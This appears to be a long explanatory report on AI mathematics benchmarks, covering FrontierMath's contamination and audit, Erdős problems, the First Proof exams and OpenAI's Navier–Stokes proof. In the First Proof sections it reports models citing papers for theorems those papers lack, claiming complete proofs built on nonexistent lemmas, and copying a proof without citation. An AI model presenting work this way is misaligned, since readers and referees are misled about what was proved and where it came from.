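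| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The ten-point difference on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction contamination would produce, but with only 53 held-out problems it could easily be chance. Epoch found that neither this difference nor the one on Tier 4 was statistically significant. The comparison also assumes that the held-out problems are as hard as the others, and the Tier 4 results suggest that the held-out problems there may be easier. The held-out set protects less against contamination on Tiers 1–3 than on Tier 4, because OpenAI has the Tiers 1–3 held-out questions, though not their solutions.

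These results make it less likely that OpenAI was training its models on the answers in 2026. They are only indirect evidence about o3 in December 2024, and outsiders cannot test that version now.

Published work can also contain part of the solution to a private problem. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work on a Tier 4 problem no earlier model had solved. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

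### Could anyone reproduce the 25%?

Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's test because the model was internal. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. By September 2025 no model had reached 25% in Epoch's tests, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 came closest with 24.83%, and o3 was fifth. So for about nine months, OpenAI's announced score was higher than any score Epoch had measured.

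Part of the explanation is that the version of o3 OpenAI released was tuned more for speed and everyday use than the one it had tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives other possible reasons. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better software around the model, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The choice of problems probably can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180 problems, the released o3 would have scored only 16% on them.

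Computing could account for much more. In Epoch's early tests, a model had to finish within about 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were exceeding it more often. Repeated attempts also raise scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single attempt, but 46% at least once in 32 attempts. The second figure overstates the benefit, since a model normally has to pick one answer without knowing which of its attempts is right. Even so, a percentage means little unless the tester also reports how much computing the model used.

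The released o3's lower score does not show that OpenAI misreported the earlier one. But the 25% figure misled anyone who took it in December to describe the product OpenAI would sell in April.

### The price of a private test

FrontierMath's questions were private, so most mathematicians could not check them. OpenAI could see them, even though Epoch was using them to test its models. At the launch, Epoch rechecked a random sample and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. OpenAI later noticed more errors than expected, according to henry, and Epoch began an audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed.

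In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final share was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 for version 2, released on 12 June. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, all the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. So the faulty version had ranked the models fairly well but understated what they could do.

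The dispute led some mathematicians to ask for tests without secrecy agreements. In *Open open benchmarks*, posted on a forum for Lean users, Ericson (2025) suggested that the users write their own. Anyone could then check the questions for mistakes, but the questions would soon end up in training data.

Testers can avoid some of this by running the system themselves. When Epoch tested Google's AI co-mathematician on Tier 4, its staff typed in the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems. Epoch used an outside hosting company for data security when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, but neither precaution helps outsiders find a faulty question.

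### What Epoch changed

After the dispute, Epoch promised to disclose sponsors publicly and to tell contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part. It now states on the benchmark's pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no secrecy agreement and would have published the results whatever they were.

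OpenAI kept most of its access. In early 2026 it had all 290 private questions in Tiers 1–3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 with their solutions. No other AI company had any of this. Epoch's remedy was mainly disclosure and a held-out set, which left OpenAI with an advantage over its competitors.

### Scores at the end of 2026

In June 2026 Epoch measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then announced 98% on Tier 4. The benchmark's whole history fits into two years:

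| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – | Epoch |
| December 2024 | o3, unreleased | about 25% | – | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3, released | about 10% | – | Epoch |
| By September 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% | – | Epoch |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch |
| June 2026 (version 2) | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Epoch |
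| September 2026 (version 2) | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | OpenAI |

The jump between early 2026 and June is partly due to the corrected questions. Version 2 of Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Astra's score means it missed one.

Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Pantone had written this problem too, and this time he found the model's solution quite close to his own. Epoch declared the tier saturated, a little over a year after suggesting that some of its problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Tier 4 no longer distinguishes between the best models, regardless of who has access to the questions.

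### Problems without known answers

Epoch had already started a collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with money from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Epoch released a pilot in January 2026 and expanded the set to 50 problems in July. It owns the set, and any company can buy access to the programs that check the answers, though so far only OpenAI has done so. Nobody knew the solutions when Epoch chose the problems, so early access to the questions helps a company much less than it did with the older tiers.

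One of the problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude, and Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

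Deciding who deserves the credit has been harder than checking the answers. One day earlier, Epoch had credited humans alone with solving another problem on the list, which asks for an equation whose solutions have a pattern of symmetries called the Mathieu group M23. Its solvers had used AI, and one of them said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. According to the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases in September and recommends counting them as AI solutions if a study allows only two categories.

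Epoch has also had to revise its view of which problems matter. In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI celebrated the solution of a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had tried and failed to prove several times since 2019. In July 2026 Epoch removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch had rated problems cautiously to avoid this, since downgrading a problem after its solution would be disappointing. The decision may be mathematically right, but a test loses some of its value if its makers judge a problem's importance after AI has solved it.

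Epoch intended the collection to provide a "denominator" for AI's successes, meaning a fixed list of problems against which to count them. It runs each major new model four times on every problem. It doesn't give each model a percentage score, because it retires problems once somebody solves them. In June 2026 it also stopped showing failed attempts on its website, so readers can see which problems have been solved but not how many attempts failed first.

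In Epoch's other test of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra 68 Erdős conjectures, and it solved 2 of them, or 3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4.

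## Two tests run by mathematicians: the Erdős problems and First Proof

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see most of it. Mathematicians run two other tests of AI that no company owns. One is a public website that collects Paul Erdős's problems and became a test without anyone planning it. The other is First Proof, an exam that eleven mathematicians set in February 2026, partly because they were tired of learning about AI's progress from the companies that sell it. One of them, Daniel Spielman of Yale, complained to Scientific American that those companies' staff write almost all the papers on the subject, which makes the papers look like "a bit of an advertisement".

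### What "open" means on the Erdős site

Erdős posed problems in papers and lectures throughout his life, and offered money for some of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public online database of Erdős's problems. Each entry has a number, references to where Erdős mentioned the problem, its status and a discussion thread.

The status "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Finding the solutions was useful, but it was evidence that the model could search the literature,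 and Weil had presented it as evidence that the model could prove new theorems.

In January 2026, Problem 728 became the first on the site that mathematicians recognized as solved by an AI on its own. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how they came to agree. The problem as stated on the site was vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. For a while, people also believed that one of the AI solutions had relied on a human's observation, but Terence Tao and others vouched that it had not. Then KoishiChan, a reader who had often found supposedly new AI solutions in old papers, found none for this problem. The credit therefore depends on a few volunteers and an unsuccessful search, and an old paper could still turn up.

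### Aletheia's 700 problems

Google DeepMind tried the list more systematically. Its system Aletheia, which it built on Gemini Deep Think, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it. The researchers used it on 700 problems labelled "open" and had human experts evaluate what came through an automatic screening. *From Solvers to Research* gives the outcome:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of 700 |
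|---|---|---|
| Dealt with in some way | 13 | 1.9% |
| – solution already in the literature | 8 | 1.1% |
| – apparently new solution by the AI | 5 | 0.7% |

More than half of the 13 problems were not really open, so Weil's mistake was easy to make. Unlike Weil, Google's researchers looked for earlier solutions and reported them. The number of new solutions is not quite settled, since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with four.

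Because Google's researchers gave the total, readers can see that the success rate was below 1%. That rate applies only to this list and to an early 2026 system. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* notes that OpenAI's Pro models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 later solved many more Erdős problems.

Some people concluded from these successes that Erdős's problems were trivialities nobody had bothered to solve. Bloom answered on 16 April 2026 with a list of ten that mathematicians had worked on seriously. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually. Thirty-four days later, OpenAI announced that it had settled one of the ten.

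### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and later offered $500 for an answer either way.

If the points form a square grid with unit spacing, most of them have four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n pairs. Erdős found that a longer distance gives more pairs. A grid point has 12 others at distance 5. Four are five steps away in a straight line, and eight are three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6n pairs in a large grid, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns the distance 5 into 1. At distance √65 each point has 16 neighbours, and at √325 it has 24.

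The number of neighbours keeps growing with bigger grids and better-chosen distances, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. For every ε > 0, however small, he expected at most n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is much higher, about n^(4/3).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, gave a shorter version of its argument. The starting point is to treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are then one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems, in which each number has f complex coordinates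 instead of one:

1. The chosen numbers form a regular grid in this higher-dimensional space.
2. Among them are a great many whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Call these the steps.
3. Take all grid points whose coordinates are below some fixed size. Adding a step to a point that isn't too near the edge leads to another point in the collection.
4. Keep only the first coordinate of each point. This flattens the collection onto the plane without merging any points, and two points that differed by a step are now exactly one unit apart.

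The gain comes from letting f grow. The number of points n is at most Aᶠ and the number of pairs is at least Bᶠ, for some A and B that do not depend on f. If B is larger than A, then

$$\text{pairs} \;\ge\; B^f = (A^f)^{\log B/\log A} \;\ge\; n^{\log B/\log A}$$

and the exponent is above 1. With A = 100 and B = 110, for instance, it would be about 1.02 however large f became. The difficulty is to find number systems with more and more coordinates for which A and B stay fixed. Number theorists already had a way to build them, which goes back to Golod and Shafarevich.

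The worked example in the shorter proof has an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that proof, soon raised the exponent to 1.014 (Senger, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, 2026). Other people could join in at once because OpenAI had published its proof. The day after OpenAI's announcement, somebody asked on the forum MathOverflow about the best possible exponent, a question cited in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

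### How mathematicians checked the disproof

Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. Litt was soon convinced. Others received the proof by email, and nine of them wrote the joint paper, which contains the shorter version and their individual comments. One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and commented instead on what it meant for AI.

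Bloom confirmed that the model's original proof was completely valid. The human version is simpler because Sawin noticed that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. According to the paper, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The mathematicians also read the model's reasoning, mostly attempts to construct a counterexample, but they could not run the model themselves.

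Alon wrote that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, and Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals, without hesitation. But Gowers had at first misheard the news and believed for one night that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a machine might come across a counterexample by trying many things.

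Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert find it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the known grid, and to try number systems with more and more coordinates. He guesses that the series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for the best human result on a related question of Erdős's. This measure is still informal, and a short hint can be very hard to think of. Most experts believed the conjecture, so few tried to refute it. Those who did had little to guide them, because the natural generalization keeps the number system fixed and enlarges the grid, and Sawin showed that this only reproduces Erdős's old bound. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, once looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but found the idea too intimidating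 to pursue.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who worked on the model's proof would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for it. She adds that nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. The model seems to have contributed persistence on an unpopular approach and knowledge that few specialists in this kind of geometry have.

Like Tao, Wood warned that reporting a single success leaves out the failures. She also complained that the model's paper did not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas. Readers assume that a human author who doesn't cite such work didn't know about it, but a language model has probably trained on it. That makes it harder to judge how much of the argument was new.

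### First Proof: ten lemmas and an encrypted answer sheet

Nobody knows beforehand how hard a famous open problem is, which is a big disadvantage in a test. The eleven organizers of First Proof instead used problems they had already solved. Each question was a lemma, a small theorem on the way to a larger one, that had come up in one organizer's work. Its proof was about five pages or less, and the organizer had not yet put it online or presented it in public. The organizers tried about 20 such questions on public models, dropped any for which the AI found an earlier answer, and chose ten, from fields as different as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra.

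On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues published the questions and gave everyone about a week to solve them. They also published an encrypted file of the answers, so that they could not change the answers later. Nobody funded the project, and none of the organizers worked for an AI company. They called it an experiment rather than a benchmark because it had only ten questions and no marking scheme.

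The organizers gave the best public models one attempt at each question. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. Question 9 was a poor choice because a nearly identical proof already existed. An archived copy of an organizer's website also contained a sketch of the proof for question 1, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps. Outside groups linked several models together to check one another's work, but this solved only one more problem.

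Together, OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved about eight of the ten questions, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, while everyone else had managed three. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten just as the answers came out. Its chief scientist thought six had a high chance of being correct, but the company soon withdrew its claim about question 2, leaving five. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one.

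### A second round with referees

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions from the pilot were nearly impossible to vet, and that the organizers could not always tell how much the AI had done without human guidance. For the second round, the organizers founded a nonprofit, recruited 30 expert referees and ran every system themselves.

Each entry had to be a program that called models publicly available by 28 May. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further contact. First Proof ran the programs on cloud machines it controlled, recorded the computing used and published the logs afterwards. The problems came from new contributors, who had to promise not to work for AI companies between March and September. When they tried their problems on models beforehand, they used a service under which the companies kept no data.

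The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They did not know which system had written which solution, because the organizers had given the systems animal names. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors settled on one of four verdicts, from "essentially flawless" to rejection. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, which a competent mathematician could be trusted to make without another review.

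Foundations paid for part of the work, and Anthropic and OpenAI made unrestricted donations. Some of the companies' money went to the referees as modest research grants, but none went to the editors or directors. A test funded partly by the companies being tested needs safeguards, and the anonymous grading and published logs are reasonable ones.

Of the large companies, only OpenAI entered. The other three systems were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check and correct the work. The verdicts published by Abouzaid and colleagues give these totals:

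| System | Main model | Passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil might have passed seven problems, but errors on OpenAI's servers prevented it from submitting anything for problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved without a harness. Some other verdicts were close, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as six or seven and ChatGPT's as four or five. Princeton's team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run, so its score probably understates what its system could do.

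### What the referees found

How hard a problem was for people was a poor guide to how hard it was for the models. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four or five months of serious effort into problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his time on problem 4 for about two weeks, and no system solved it. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $951. ChatGPT's attempt cited an earlier paper by Guth for essentially the theorem it had to prove, but that paper contains no such theorem.

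The models did best when something similar was already in print. Richard Schwartz's problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved after about four years of work on and off. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two even kept his point labels without citing his paper, and the third cited it only as background. The referees passed all three because they had instructions not to fail correct mathematics for bad citations. They said copying like this could have led to immediate rejection at a journal.

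At least one solution did more than adapt known work. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil used a different method from the human authors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Problem 3 is easier to state, and it gives an idea of how much judgement goes into a grade. Suppose several switches have weights that add up to 1, and each switch is on with probability p, independently of the others. For which p is there always a probability of at least p that the switches that are on have a total weight of at least p? It fails for p = 0.4. With three switches of weight 1/3, at least two must be on, and the probability of that is

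$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 = 0.352$$

which is less than 0.4. Mathematicians suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but the problem's authors could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed that connection. It proved the inequality for fractions of the form 1/k and for those of the form 2/k with k at least 6, and the second family seems to be new. ChatGPT claimed the whole range up to 1/3, using two lemmas that are not in the papers it cited. The referees passed ProofCouncil's partial answer and rejected ChatGPT's complete one. A program that compared final answers would have had trouble with either.

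### Why the companies did better in February

Better models, more computing, human help and selection of the best outputs could all explain why the companies' internal systems solved five or six problems in the pilot while public models solved two. The comparison was also uneven, because the organizers deliberately gave the public models only one attempt, and the figure of eight for the companies combines results from two different systems.

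OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses that the company's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. Google's team said that Aletheia had worked with "absolutely no human intervention", but outsiders could not check this.

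Choosing among several attempts can greatly raise the success rate. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The benefit is smaller when the people choosing can't reliably recognize a correct proof. OpenAI's experts, for example, were wrong about question 2.

There is also some evidence that the models improved. OpenAI was still training its model during the week of the pilot. An early version solved questions 9 and 10, the same two that public models had solved, and later versions solved at least three more by the company's estimate. This looks like improvement from training, although the staff's suggestions could account for part of it. In the second round, the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five of ten problems in one attempt, without human help. The problems were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable,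 but the result is hard to explain unless the models had become much better since February.

Extra computing is probably a smaller part of the explanation. In the second round, ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much to run as ChatGPT alone. It solved two problems that ChatGPT had failed, but lost one because of the server errors. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and passed on the same number of problems. So a harness can help, but spending more does not guarantee a better result.

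After OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, the developers of a harness called Colosseum gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a public model, with internet access switched off. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that after 15 rounds of exploration the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's disproof. If that is right, a public model with enough computing power could get much of the way to the best internal result of the time. But the developers chose the problem knowing that AI could solve it, which OpenAI had not known. Tartaglia had a similar advantage when he heard that somebody already had a rule for solving cubic equations.

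For the systems that took part, the second round could rule out some of these explanations. Nobody could coach a system during the run or choose among its answers, though a harness could still choose automatically among its own drafts. The organizers also published the cost of each solution, so computing was no longer a hidden factor. They describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", and the "near" seems right, since the models still ran on the companies' computers.

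The round could not explain the February gap, because it did not include the systems that had done best in February. The rule about public models excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026) points out in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. In March, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, had still talked of testing internal models as long as First Proof could run them. The final rule made sense for a project meant to inform mathematicians about tools they can use. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal tests, would have liked the round to include the internal models, to find out how capable the best systems were.

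### The third round

First Proof held a third round in October 2026, with ten new problems whose proofs could be up to 12 pages long. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which had still been internal at the beginning of August. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number each system got right:

| System | Main model | Correct, of 10 |
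|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

According to First Proof (2026), every problem received at least one correct solution. ProofCouncil again solved two more problems than the OpenAI model when each had a chance to answer, but this time it cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the OpenAI model. MerLean used the same model and solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness can also make a model perform worse. Anthropic took part for the first time. Its system declined to answer five problems, which was sensible because wrong solutions lost marks in this round, and solved three of the other five.

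Humanize was the first entry to use an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and all its solutions contained major errors. The referees thought it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Open-weight models matter for outside testing because researchers can keep them and repeat a test years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. First Proof plans to test the two types separately in January 2027.

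## The Navier–Stokes proof and the rumour that started it

A month before First Proof's third round, OpenAI set an internal model to work on the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, which are much harder than First Proof's. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in less than four days. OpenAI had started because of a rumour that somebody else had already solved two of the six. The rumour was false, but two mathematicians had solved a closely related problem, and they had been putting their unpublished drafts into one of OpenAI's products.

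### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every small piece of a moving fluid. Engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft, weather and blood flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

where u is the velocity at each point. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a piece of fluid as it moves along. The right side adds up whatever pushes it: friction with the fluid around it (ν is the viscosity, high for honey and low for water), differences in the pressure p, and an outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation rules out compression.

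The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth forever, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call such unlimited growth a singularity or blowup.

A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity y grows at the rate y² and starts at 1, then y = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and becomes infinite at time 1. If friction changes the growth rate to y² − 2y, then y shrinks when it starts at 1 but still blows up when it starts at 3. In the Navier–Stokes equations, the term (u·∇)u feeds the motion back into itself, as y² does, and viscosity damps it. For about 90 years nobody could prove whether viscosity always prevents blow-up.

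No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe the fluid at a blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that this has no immediate practical consequences, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas real fluids consist of molecules.

The official problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one settles it. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Under statements C and D, a fluid in those two settings can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its energy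 stays finite. The proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that the official wording of the problem allows a force, though this may look like a loophole. It is easy to find a force that makes a fluid blow up by choosing a motion that does so, putting it into the equation and solving for the force, f. But this force will normally become infinite too. For it to stay smooth, the other terms in the equation must become enormous and still cancel almost exactly.

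OpenAI's model achieved this with a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand as it speeds up. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. If a ball of fluid halves in radius while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per litre rises fourfold, so its total energy halves.

The general approach came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a solution from an infinite sequence of smooth layers whose sum blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so the method did not meet the Millennium problem's conditions.

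### A year of work and an 88-hour search

Tristan Buckmaster, a fluid dynamicist at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had presented the Jacobian counterexample in July, spent about a year trying to make that force smooth. They describe this as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and had their breakthrough on 15 August. A week later they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force. Mathematicians had long seen Euler as the way to reach Navier–Stokes. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University calls it "the natural path" in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations*.

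| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Breakthrough on Euler | |
| 22 August | Lean check finished | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and starts its agents |
| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Lean check finished after another 17 hours; contacts the pair |
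| 7 September | Publish Euler and two related results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof and Lean files about 12 hours later |

OpenAI used groups of agents, which were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the web and send one another messages. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D. OpenAI also gave the system easier problems, including whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without any force. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that such solutions can blow up.

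This persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. Euler had taken 50 of the 88 hours, so the concentrated effort lasted at most about 38. During this effort, staff used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. A released model, GPT-6 Astra, then did the Lean work.

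The agents produced 300 billion tokens on all the problems. About 130 billion of these, roughly as much text as a million novels, were on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million. Peter Woit of Columbia University mentions an estimate of over $10 million for this problem in *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), but doesn't say whose it is.

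These figures are rough. A public price normally includes a profit, but the internal model may cost more to run than Astra, and Willison counted only the text the agents wrote, not what they read. Still, every estimate is well above the $1 million prize, so the money cannot have been the reason for the effort. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. The Clay Institute would in any case not award it until at least two years after publication, and only if mathematicians generally accepted the proof.

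### Where the rumour came from

The rumour was mostly wrong. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace it, and eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reproduces his posts. He found that OpenAI employees were spreading it and none of them could name a source outside the company. He later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture true. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved neither, and their work concerned solutions breaking down, which pointed towards the Navier–Stokes conjecture being false.

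Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had acted on "rumors on the internet". Woit could find no such rumour online from 1 September. The best-known rumour, a prediction on X that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes, appeared on 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had been running for days.

How the news travelled matters because a private conversation could have revealed the pair's method as well as their success. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had let its AI pursue a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work", although he thought it unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's work. OpenAI says instead that it covered all four versions of the problem and realized only later whose work the rumour was about.

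### What each side says

Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing about somebody else's work. Buckmaster says he asked when OpenAI had sent the first prompt and got no direct answer for some time. He says OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent the prompt within the previous few days, which fits the 1 September date that OpenAI later published.

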